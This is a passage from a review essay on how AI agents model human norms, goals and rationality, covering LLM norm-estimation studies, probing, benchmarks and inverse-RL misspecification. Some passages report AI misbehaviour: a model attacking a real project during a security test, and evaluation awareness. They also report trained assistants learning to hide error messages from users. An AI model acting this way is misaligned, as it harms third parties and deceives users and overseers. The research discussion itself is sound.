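The comparison favours the models because they predicted an average while the people gave their own opinions. Suppose half the raters give whistling in a lift a 3 and half give it a 7. The average is 5, so everyone who answers honestly is off by 2, while a model that predicts 5 gets a perfect score. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is already an estimate of what society thinks, but this is only partly convincing. A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), removes the problem by asking 320 people to estimate the averages too. The six models it tested still clearly beat the average person.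 Many people gave extreme answers even when estimating an average.

So Heitzig and Potham's claim holds up well for averages in the United States. The models tend to make the same remaining errors, which is less reassuring. The table shows how far each model's estimate was above or below the human average.

| Scenario | Human average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
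| Reading in class | 7.9 | −2.6 | −0.2 | −5.7 | −4.9 |
| Reading in church | 6.4 | −3.7 | +1.6 | −4.1 | −1.5 |
| Mumbling at the cinema | 4.0 | −2.7 | −2.1 | −2.8 | −3.0 |
| Kissing at the cinema | 4.6 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +2.2 | +1.5 |
| Drinking water at a job interview | 5.4 | +2.5 | +2.9 | +1.5 | +2.0 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that people who hear "reading in church" think of hymns and scripture, while most of the models interpret it as reading a novel. Mumbling is the politest way to talk during a film, even though it sounds rude. Because the models err in the same direction, an agent gains little by consulting a second model. People's errors differ from person to person, so averaging a group of human estimates helps a lot, and the follow-up found that combining human and model estimates worked best.

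Another problem is that the ratings in these studies measure what people think one should do, while Heitzig and Potham's agent needs π⁰ and μ, which describe what people do and what they expect others to do. Most people would probably give a low rating to checking a phone throughout dinner, but many of them do it anyway, so an agent that treated ratings as predictions would underestimate how often it happens.

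### Ninety societies

A model could succeed in one country by knowing that country, or by knowing roughly what people everywhere think. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, distinguished these possibilities using a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Its 150 scenarios combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations. Four models estimated the average rating in each society.

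| Model | Estimated differences between societies, as a share of the measured ones | Average correlation with the measured pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

The middle column means that if two societies actually differ by two points on a scenario, a model will typically rate them about one point apart. The last column is more troubling because it shows how well models identify which society is stricter. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.3 means that a model shown two random societies orders them correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

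The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, possibly because people write about cultural differences over kissing but rarely about where it is odd to read a newspaper. This is a problem for an agent that learns default policies from text, because people have the least reason to write down the customs they follow without thinking.

Asking in the local language helped a little, but not with Algeria and Saudi Arabia. The researchers had used the same Arabic questionnaire in both countries, and no model recovered the measured difference between them in either language. When the researchers named no society, the models' answers were closest to the ones they gave for the United States, or second closest in one case. In the average society, 70% of the survey's respondents were students, but GPT-5 did hardly better when asked about students specifically,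 so this skew probably doesn't explain the result.

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) found that people's judgements vary within a country as well as between countries, so even a perfect national average would miss some of that variation. The bias may also extend beyond etiquette. In *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, Dolan (2026) describes a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of others.

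The norms for an AI agent may also differ from the norms for a person. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) uses the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept. People rated many of the same divisions as less appropriate when a language model made them on somebody's behalf. Most existing text about norms covers how people should behave, so a model could learn all of it correctly and still misjudge how people will react to the model itself.

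### Where the knowledge sits

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents store each norm as a rule with a probability attached, so anyone can read the rules and their probabilities directly. A language model has no such list. Training adjusts billions of weights to predict text, and the weights that help the model with queues also help it with grammar and arithmetic. To find out what the model has learned about a norm, researchers have to question it, and its answers depend on the wording. When Eriksson and colleagues replaced "people" with "university students" in the question, GPT-5's new estimates correlated only 0.73 with its old ones across societies, although the human averages for students and for everyone were almost identical.

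The form of the answers can also mislead. Claude Sonnet 4's estimates for the American scenarios clustered at a few values, such as 1.25, 2.35 and 7.85. Strimling and colleagues think this clustering may reflect coarser categories inside the model. It could equally be a quirk in how the model writes numbers, and we can't tell which from the estimates alone.

Researchers can also look inside a model with a probe, a simple classifier that they train on its activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a text. To test whether a model registers that a user is elderly, they collect conversations with users of known age, record the activations h at some layer, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

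P(elderly | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

is high for the elderly users and low for the rest. If the probe works on new conversations, then the activations contain information about age.

Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, did this with a chat version of Llama 2, a language model from 2023. Their probes could read off a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They then intervened by adding a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations:

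h′ = h + c × w

This pushed the model towards treating the user as, say, older or better educated, and its answers changed to match. They also built a dashboard that lets users see and correct what the model has inferred about them.

A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. For example, an elderly user's writing style may leave traces that a probe can detect even if nothing later in the model uses them. Intervening on the activations and seeing the answers change is better evidence of use, although a large intervention may also change other things, such as the tone. A failed probe proves little, since the model may hold the information in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

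Probing for what a user wants is also much harder than probing for the user's age. To train a probe for "wants to be told the truth about her essay", researchers have to label conversations by whether the user wanted that. If they base the labels on what users asked for, the probe will learn to detect that instead, and it may differ from what users wanted. Labelling therefore runs into Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, even though the researchers can see inside the model. Probes are more useful for checking whether a model has inferred things about its user that don't appear in its replies, and whether those inferences are wrong.

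### Proposing goals and simulating people

Heitzig and Potham also hope to take the list of possible goals from language models. Asked what somebody might want in a café, a language model will list coffee, a seat, the toilet and the wifi. But as with the library and the clinic, the agent's behaviour would depend on whether the model happened to list "coffee" once or six kinds of coffee. A list for inverse planning has a similar problem, because a goal that the model leaves out gets a prior of zero, and no observed behaviour can raise its probability.

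Language models have a better record in narrower roles. Ying and colleagues used GPT-3 only for its knowledge of how people talk. They used it to judge how likely an instruction was under each plan, but didn't use it to generate goals or plans. They gave it only the actions that mattered in a plan, such as handing over a key, and a few examples of how people phrase requests. They chose a smaller version of GPT-3 because its probabilities were reasonably accurate and the task didn't need the fluency of a larger one.

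Another approach is to have the model predict what a person will do without first inferring their goals. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a language model further trained on 288,307 records of individual people, containing 1.4 million decisions. It predicted individuals' behaviour up to 28.4% more accurately than the leading general-purpose models, a relative gain that could mean, for example, a rise from 50% to 64%. When Chiron simulated social science experiments, its errors in estimating effect sizes were 82% to 94% smaller than those of the general-purpose models.

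These large gains suggest that general models don't yet hold everything about human behaviour that researchers can teach them. Training on text teaches a model a great deal about what people say they do, and training on records of decisions adds what they actually did.

Even Chiron wouldn't supply the whole human model that Heitzig and Potham's agent needs, because a goal-conditioned policy also has to cover goals that the woman in the café has never had. Records contain only what people did with the goals they actually had, and rarely include the goals themselves. A language model can fill the gap by predicting what someone who came in only to use the toilet would do, but nobody can check that prediction against the woman's behaviour.

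### What users leave out

An assistant has to apply what it knows about people without being told that it is relevant. *Where Norms and References Collide* examines a basic case, in which a robot has to use everyday norms to work out what a request refers to. If a diner asks a waiter to take "the plate", for example, the waiter takes the empty one. In the paper's tests, even the strongest models struggled with such cases.

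In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks with a hidden requirement. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old documents to free up space without saying that it should keep active projects and files with no backup. The agent could discover the requirement by looking around before it acted. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks.

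That figure is a poor guide to how often an assistant would fail at ordinary requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, who work for the data company Labelbox, kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. They did have independent reviewers check that each hidden requirement was something users in general would expect, which many such tests don't do.

The online-shopping test *EComAgentBench* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison, because the same model faces stated and unstated requirements within the same tasks. GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of the requirements visible in the user's request, but only about 70% of those it had to gather from a description of the user or by asking questions. Across seven models, average accuracy fell from 51.8% on tasks with at most one implied requirement to 27.2% on tasks with three or more. Adding stated requirements had no such effect,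 so the tasks are harder because requirements are implied, not because there are more of them to remember.

The most recent of these tests is *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from October. It takes 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a directory or writing a sales report, and removes or blurs one kind of information at a time. Huang and colleagues ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with four sets of software around them, for 20,160 runs in total. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated how much answers would have helped. They took each run in which an agent asked something and replaced its result with the same agent's success rate when it had full information.

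| What the agent was told | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both | Did both, if its questions had been answered (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

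Agents mostly failed to finish when the goal was missing, which a user would notice. When the rules were missing, they finished as often as before but broke the rules nearly every time, and a user might not notice that at all. The last column also gives a rough estimate of how often agents asked a question. If asking raised the chance of success from zero to the usual 76.5%, then agents asked in about a third of the runs with a missing goal (a gain of 24.1 points) and in about one in 25 of the runs with missing rules (a gain of 3.2 points).

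The zero in the bottom row means that no system succeeded even once, which suggests that some of the rules were impossible to guess. In a scheduling task, for example, the full version forbids access to certain protected information, and the version with missing rules leaves out the ban. A new employee might well have opened the same files, and Huang and colleagues don't report how people would have done. But a new employee who was unsure could ask, and the agents rarely did. An agent can know a lot about norms in general and still not suspect that one applies to the files it is working with.

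### Knowing a norm and acting on it

When Huang and colleagues spelled out the rules, agents followed them in 98.7% of runs. The agents' failures when rules were left unstated therefore seem to come from not inferring the rules rather than from disregarding them. A model can also identify an act as wrong and still do it.

After a model attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test, the UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when the institute asked the model separately about such an attack, it often judged the attack harmful. Newer models from the same developer attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

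Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's penalty formula helps to separate the two kinds of failure. In the café example, a robot that gave the norm a probability of only 10% went to the free counter out of ignorance. A robot that is 95% sure of the norm, but loses only 2 units by breaking it, expects to lose 1.9 and goes there knowingly to gain 5. A test that asks the model about the norm measures only how probable it thinks the norm is. (A language model doesn't literally compute this formula, and the model in the institute's test may simply not have considered the norm while it was working on its task.)

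An agent's design affects how much it matters whether its language model cares about norms or only knows them. Heitzig and Potham's agent would use its human model to predict people, then choose its actions by a separate formula. A language model that knows the norms but doesn't care about them could still supply those predictions. In most assistants in use today, the same language model predicts people and chooses what to do. On the fourth view, that agents should follow norms themselves, such a model must follow norms as well as score well at predicting them.

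### What developers tell their models

Developers specify some norms and goals themselves, rather than relying only on what a model picks up from text. OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Under the spec, within limits that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight, a model should serve what people value and treat their instructions as usually the clearest signal of what they value.

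Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models puts more emphasis on the goals and unstated standards behind a user's instruction. Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

The two approaches probably lead to the same result when a user asks an assistant to delete old files. The instruction is to delete, the goal is to free up space, and the unstated standard is that the assistant should keep the only copy of a thesis. A model that serves what the user values will keep the thesis under either document.

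OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts could lead to different behavior when an instruction conflicts with a goal. Suppose the man who checks his phone at dinner has told his assistant he wants to stop, then one evening tells it to turn his notifications back on. On OpenAI's account, the new instruction is ordinarily the best evidence of what he values. On Anthropic's, the assistant should also consider the goal he mentioned earlier, but the decision is his. Either assistant would probably turn the notifications on, though Claude might be more likely to remind him of his goal first.

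In the third view's terms, both companies supply a normative assumption. OpenAI's is about how much an instruction counts as evidence, and Anthropic's is about what else counts. Neither company could have learned its assumption by watching users. Neither document could list all the unstated standards, so the model has to find them in what it learned from text or from the situation. OpenAI has gone further in this direction by retiring much of its detailed guidance on style, because it thinks more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. In AM-Bench, agents broke rules without asking in those situations.

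## How errors in the human model distort what is inferred

Every kind of human model contains errors. An assistant that fills in what its user left unsaid, for example, will sometimes guess wrong. Some errors are harmless, but others lead the agent to infer the opposite of what people want.

Suppose two people share an assistant that has to choose option X or option Y for both of them. In the past, person 1 has picked X over Y 73% of the time, and person 2 has picked Y over X 88% of the time. Under the Boltzmann formula, these percentages reveal β times the difference in value between the options:

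β × gap = ln( share / (1 − share) )

This comes to about 1 for person 1 and 2 for person 2. If the assistant assumes β = 1 for both, X is worth 1 more than Y to person 1, and Y is worth 2 more than X to person 2, so Y has the higher total. But if person 2 is a careful chooser with a β of 4, the same choices mean Y is worth only 0.5 more to her, and X has the higher total.

The error is harmless while the assistant serves person 2 alone, because she prefers Y at any positive β. It does damage once the assistant weighs her preference against somebody else's. Choices reveal only the product of β and the gap, so someone who cares a lot looks the same as someone who chooses carefully. (Adding up the values also assumes that one unit means as much to person 1 as to person 2, which their choices can't show either.)

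### Which errors an agent can afford

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which mistakes an agent can make about one person and still infer the right reward function. Their agent has unlimited data and assumes a fixed planner, which avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem. By their loose standard, the inferred reward function is right if it has the same best policies as the true one. Their strict standard also requires it to rank all the other policies in the same order.

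An agent that assumes people always choose the best action tolerates no error, even by the loose standard. An agent that assumes Boltzmann rationality tolerates much more. By the loose standard, it works for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other, whatever the pattern of her mistakes. By the strict standard, it tolerates only a wrong β. Suppose a customer likes coffee best, then tea, then water, but orders coffee 60% of the time, water 30% and tea 10%, because the water stands by the till. The agent will correctly bring her coffee, but when the coffee runs out it will bring her water, even though she prefers tea.

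Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a similar limit for people who are still learning what they like. If the agent knows only that a person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero, it can in general infer only her preferred action in each state, not how she ranks the other actions.

Even the more robust results require the agent to know the person's discount factor and what each action leads to. Suppose an evening course takes a woman 99 units of effort now and brings her 100 units of benefit a step later. Her discount factor is 0.99, so she is indifferent. The agent assumes 0.98 and knows neither amount. It can explain her indifference by an effort of 98 and a benefit of 100, since 0.98 × 100 = 98, or equally well by an effort of 98,000 and a benefit of 100,000. If an assistant then used the larger amounts to plan for her with the correct discount factor, it would value the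 course at 0.99 × 100,000 − 98,000 = 1,000 and push her to enrol. Reversing the signs of both amounts explains her indifference equally well, but implies that she should not enrol. If the agent had used 0.99 for both inference and planning, the amounts would have cancelled in its plans too.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not always give nearly correct conclusions, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. Any error in the discount factor or about what actions lead to, however small, can produce a distance of 0.5, which they call very large. With any continuous planner, including the Boltzmann one, a tiny error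 in predicted behaviour can produce a distance close to 1.

That last result is less serious than it sounds. With β = 1, a woman who values the queue 0.01 more than the counter joins it 50.25% of the time, and one who values it 0.01 less joins it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in how often she joins therefore reverses the inferred preference. The distance measure counts this as a complete failure, although neither woman would much mind getting the option she values less. An agent with nothing else to weigh would still act on the reversed preference, even if it were this weak.

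The discount result also depends on how little the agent knows. If it knew that the course takes 99 units of effort, it would infer a benefit of about 101 instead of 100, and nobody would be hurt. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions could rule out the bad cases, but it is difficult to do this without also ruling out the true reward function.

### When small errors stay small

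Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the human model's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts for her true reward function.

Hong and colleagues also begin with a case where a small error is disastrous. For example, someone might set a dial anywhere between 0 and 1. She behaves as the agent assumes, except that if she has a certain rare taste, she is a billion times more likely to choose a setting within a minute band around 0.6. The band is so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly differs from the model. But if the agent happens to see her choose a setting inside it, the agent will miss strong evidence that she has the rare taste. Hong and colleagues prove that such a person exists for any set of observations of continuous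 actions. They also consider her unlikely, because her behaviour has to depart from the model at exactly the points the agent observed.

For better-behaved people, they prove a bound:

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2 / c) × divergence

The bound requires the probabilities to be "strongly log-concave" in the reward. Roughly, if making chocolate more rewarding leads someone to prefer it to vanilla, making it even more rewarding must never lead her to prefer vanilla again. The constant c measures how sharply behaviour distinguishes one reward from another. Suppose a woman values the queue 0.85 more than the counter, so a Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that she joins the queue 70% of the time, but she joins it 76% of the time. The divergence is about 0.009. If value gaps can't exceed 2 in either direction, c is about 0.1 for this model, and if her own behaviour meets the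 condition with the same c, the squared error is at most 0.18. The agent infers a gap of 1.15, so the actual squared error is 0.09.

The same approach gives only a weak guarantee for errors in the discount factor. Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence grows at most in proportion to the error, but the constant of proportionality can be very large. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, their formula allows a divergence of up to 200.

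Their experiments gave much better results than these worst cases. In small grids with lava and a tempting stop on the way to the goal, simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping or cared too little about the future. In a game of landing a spacecraft, simulated pilots misjudged the engines or were still learning. Each time, the error in the inferred reward rose smoothly with the error in the human model. Hong and colleagues then recorded 10 real people playing the landing game. The players allowed too little for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the agent's model of the players shifted from near-perfect play towards a clone of how they actually played, the agent's estimate of where they were trying to land steadily improved.

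The results were good partly because the agent had to infer only one number in each experiment, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. It therefore could not infer huge benefits and drawbacks that cancel out, as in the evening course example. Skalse and Abate's results apply when the agent knows almost nothing about the reward function, while in these experiments it knows nearly everything. An assistant in someone's home would be somewhere in between.

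### Errors in β when observations are few

Skalse and Abate found that a wrong β does no harm for one person, but they assumed unlimited data. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) studies a robot that gets only a handful of observations. In that setting β mattered a good deal, and overestimating it did much more harm than underestimating it.

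Suppose a woman prefers the counter to the queue by 1 unit but joins the queue by mistake. The agent starts with even odds on whether she prefers the queue or the counter by that amount. It also assumes a value for β, where a higher β means that people choose what they prefer more reliably. If it assumes β = 0.5, her mistake moves the odds to 1.6 to 1 in favour of the queue. If it assumes β = 10, the odds become 22,000 to 1. An agent that assumes a low β learns more slowly from people who rarely make mistakes, but it still infers the right preference eventually.

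People are also more reliable at some kinds of feedback than others. Demonstrating a task by steering a robot through it is harder than saying which of two attempts was better. A robot that uses the same β for both will trust clumsy demonstrations too much and clear comparisons too little. Ghosal and colleagues therefore had people pursue reward functions that the robot already knew, and fitted a separate β to each kind of feedback. In a study with seven users and controls made slippery on purpose, the fitted values improved inference from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people found easy. The gain was especially large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. In simulations where people were equally unreliable at both, the robot learned more from comparisons than from demonstrations.

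A fitted β also helped with simulated people who were short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moment of an experience, though usually less than knowing the exact bias did. It didn't help with optimists, who overestimate their chances of a good outcome.

### Options the person never had

If the woman in the café hasn't noticed the second counter, the queue is the only option she knows about, so an agent can't infer from her joining it whether she likes waiting. An agent that assumes she saw both counters will mistake her queueing for a choice between them.

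Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a man who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because he didn't notice the cheaper, fuller bag beside it. A robot that assumes he saw both concludes that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. To see which mistakes of this kind matter, the researchers simulated people choosing routes across grids with lava and gave a robot various wrong lists of the available routes. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that had the right list, so negative regret means that the wrong list helped.

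| How the robot's list differs from the person's | Could the person take the best route on either list? | Average regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It leaves some routes out | Yes | 0.04 |
| It adds some routes | Yes | −0.04 |
| It does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| It adds some routes | No | 0.23 |
| It does both | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the wrong list usually made no difference. The average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7. These can happen when the person's choice is the worst route on the robot's list. For example, someone with two bad options may take the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's list contains that route and several shorter ones with less lava that she couldn't take, the robot infers that she likes lava and long journeys. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a list that is too long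 rather than too short, since a list that includes all the person's real options rules out the case in the last row.

### What the person could not see

People who judge an AI system's work often see only part of it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) find that when developers train a system on these judgements as if people had seen everything, it learns to produce work that looks good to people, given what they believe about the part they can't see.

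In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working installation is worth 10 to the user, no attempt is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −8 because it is harder to fix. Half of all attempts fail. When the user sees no message, she thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant never tried.

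| What the assistant does | Average value to the user | Average value as she judges it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tries, and shows any error | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 1.0 | 4.6 |

Training on her judgements teaches the assistant to hide errors unless her suspicion of silence exceeds 62.5%. If she is too suspicious, the assistant instead produces long logs that nobody wants, to prove it did the work. Lang and colleagues prove that when what people see is fully determined by what happened, any system that such training steers away from the best policy must do at least one of these two things.

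It helps to tell the learning program what people can see and what they believe about the rest. This information led to the best policy in three of four simulated tests, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons could show how the user felt about suppression. Lang and colleagues prove that, when no such ambiguity remains, a small error in the model of people's beliefs causes only a small error in what the program infers. Skalse and Abate found no such guarantee for small errors about the discount factor.

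### Why more data does not help

Collecting more observations corrects errors due to chance. But if the human model is wrong, the agent converges with growing confidence on the reward function that best predicts people's behaviour under that model, which may be far from the true one.

Suppose the man with the peanuts values the cheaper bag 1 unit more than the flashy one and β is 1, but he notices the cheaper bag on only 40% of his trips. He then buys it on 0.4 × 73% = 29% of trips. An agent that assumes he always sees both bags compares two hypotheses, that he prefers the cheaper bag by 1 unit or the flashy bag by 1 unit. Each flashy purchase multiplies the odds on the flashy hypothesis by e ≈ 2.7, and each cheap one divides them by the same amount. After 10 typical trips, the odds are 63 to 1 in favour of the wrong hypothesis, and after 50 they are about a billion to one. If the agent can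 consider a gap of any size, it settles on a preference of 0.88 for the flashy bag. It then predicts exactly how often he buys each bag, so it can't detect the mistake from his purchases.

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans show the same effect with a procrastinator. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and starts on the last day. They compare a model that treats her as rational apart from random noise with one that allows for hyperbolic discounting, the bias behind the doughnut example. After she has waited six days, the first model assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. Once she writes it, that model attributes all her behavior to noise, and its estimate returns roughly to where it started. The second model never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

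Judging models by how well they predict may favour the wrong one. If someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, a model in which she enjoys the work is right 99% of the time. A model with the right goal but a few mistakes about her plan could easily do worse. The first model's error becomes clear only when a shortcut appears and she takes it.

Steinhardt and Evans add the harder case of a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well in almost any circumstances, so even unlimited experiments wouldn't refute it. Someone instead has to judge whether his smoking is a mistake, as the third view holds.

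### Reward models trained on comparisons

These problems also affect chatbots. Developers commonly use people's comparisons of answers to train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, and then train the chatbot to score well. They usually assume that people's choices follow the two-option Boltzmann formula, also called the Bradley–Terry model, which *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes as the most common model of human feedback.

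The formula requires a single ranking behind all the choices, and a group of people may not have one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers, a, b, c and d. People prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores can reproduce them. Suppose a and b share some trait, such as flattery, that c and d lack. By the paper's measure, comparisons between the two kinds of answer favour the trait. Yet even with unlimited data and no fitting error, the best-fitting reward model gives the answers with the trait a lower average score. The example proves that such a reversal can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

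One response is to stop fitting a single ranking to everybody. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* describes low-rank reward models, which learn a few shared scoring functions and give each person their own weights for combining them:

R_n = w_n1 × V_1 + w_n2 × V_2 + …

V_1 and V_2 are scoring functions, perhaps for brevity and warmth, and w_n1 and w_n2 are person n's weights. This model can represent people who want different things, but it doesn't solve the problem of the two people choosing between X and Y, because doubling someone's weights has the same effect on her predicted choices as doubling her β. So a developer who adds up the personal scores will still give extra influence to careful choosers.

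### Which errors do most harm

*Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. The paper compares a simulated robot that has a correct model of a person's bias with one that assumes Boltzmann rationality. For the robot with the correct model, the type of bias mattered relatively little. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further away. The robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the larger one.

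For a single person, the theory also suggests that errors in the discount factor and in what actions lead to matter more than errors in β. That ranking changes when data are scarce or when the agent compares people. A wrong list of the person's options does the most harm when it both leaves out things she could do and adds better things she couldn't. Wu and colleagues found that a badly wrong assumption about what people expect of others can prevent the inference from reaching any stable answer.

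It is hard to conclude more from these studies, because they measure harm in different units and mostly vary one part of the model at a time. None of them compares an error in habits or norms with an error in β on the same task, the comparison most relevant to Heitzig and Potham's claim about where the meaning lies.

### What can be done about it

Fitting β to each kind of feedback takes little effort and has been tried on real people, though only seven. It requires them to pursue a goal that the researcher assigns, and they may be more or less careful with their own goals. Horter and colleagues go further and vary β from one comparison to the next. They lower it where they expect a bias, so that the reward model relies less on those answers, but someone still has to judge which answers look biased.

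A wider class of models helps if it includes the right bias. The model that allowed for procrastination avoided the mistake about Alice, and in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, a robot that knew the exact bias often did far better than one with a fitted β. But a wider class isn't enough by itself, as Shah and colleagues found when their program started with no assumption about the planner.

An agent that can't identify the right planner can stay uncertain among several, as in the wider model of Alice. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side when in doubt about β. This slows learning somewhat and protects only against errors that look like noise. In the peanut example, a β of 0.1 would delay the wrong conclusion but not prevent it.

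Freedman and colleagues propose that a robot fall back on a safe behaviour when a person does something that is impossible under its model. A sudden rise in the noise needed to explain someone's behaviour, as when Alice finally wrote her paper, could serve as a similar warning. Neither would catch the mistake about the peanuts, because the wrong model fits the behaviour perfectly.

Asking the person would catch this error. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot check its list of options with the person, and *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) has people give a reason with each comparison, so that the program can learn from more than the choice alone. Questions about facts, such as "Did you see the cheaper bag?", are safer because the person can usually answer them. Relying on the answer to "Do you really want to smoke?" takes a normative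 assumption, because the question is about whether the person is making a mistake.

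## Can an assistant help people without inferring their goals?

Heitzig and Potham's agent forms no belief about what someone wants, so it avoids many of the errors in the previous section, although it can still mispredict what people will do. It could also be safe but not very useful. Their experiment, in which a robot unlocks a door for a simulated person, is too small to settle whether the agent is useful, but other researchers have built assistants on a similar principle and tested them more widely.

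### Influence in place of goals

Most of these assistants try to raise a person's empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues defined in 2005 as the channel capacity between her actions and later states of the world. Channel capacity comes from the theory of communication, where it measures how much information a line can carry. Here the message is what she does, and the signal at the other end is the state some steps later:

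empowerment = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = E[ log₂ ( P(s′ | a) / P(s′) ) ]

A is her action or sequence of actions, and S′ is the later state. P(s′ | a) is the probability of state s′ after action a, and P(s′) is the probability of s′ averaged over her actions. The maximum is taken over all the probability distributions she could use to choose her actions.

Suppose a person faces two buttons. If each opens a different door, her empowerment is 1 bit. If each opens the other button's door 10% of the time, it is 0.53 bits, and if both always open the same door, it is 0. An agent can calculate these values from its model of what the buttons do, without knowing where she wants to go.

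The calculation also ignores whether she can use the buttons. If someone secretly swaps their labels, she will open the wrong door every time, but her empowerment is still 1 bit because each button still opens a different door. Heitzig and Potham prove that their measure of power (0.85 bits for the faulty buttons) is never smaller than empowerment for a perfectly rational person facing a single choice, if ζ = 1 and each final state counts as a goal. This result doesn't hold for the woman with the swapped labels, because her chance of attaining either goal is zero.

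### Simulated kitchens

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant called effective empowerment, which measures the information in the actions a person tends to take rather than in the most informative actions she could take. A café customer who can use either counter but joins the queue on 95% of her visits has a channel capacity of 1 bit but an effective empowerment of 0.29 bits.

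The assistant estimates this quantity with neural networks. One scores how well a later state fits the current state and both players' actions, and another does the same without the person's action as input. Both learn by picking out the true later state from states that followed other moments. The difference between the two scores estimates the logarithm in the formula above, and the assistant receives that difference as its reward. It therefore earns the most reward when the person's actions strongly affect what happens later.

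Myers and colleagues first tested the assistant in a grid where a simulated person walks to a goal and the assistant can move blocks out of the way. With two blocks, it did as well as an earlier empowerment method by Du and colleagues (2020), which measures how widely the results of random moves vary. With more blocks, it did much better, and the earlier method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They then tested the assistant in *Overcooked*, where the simulated cook was a model trained to imitate human players.

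| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

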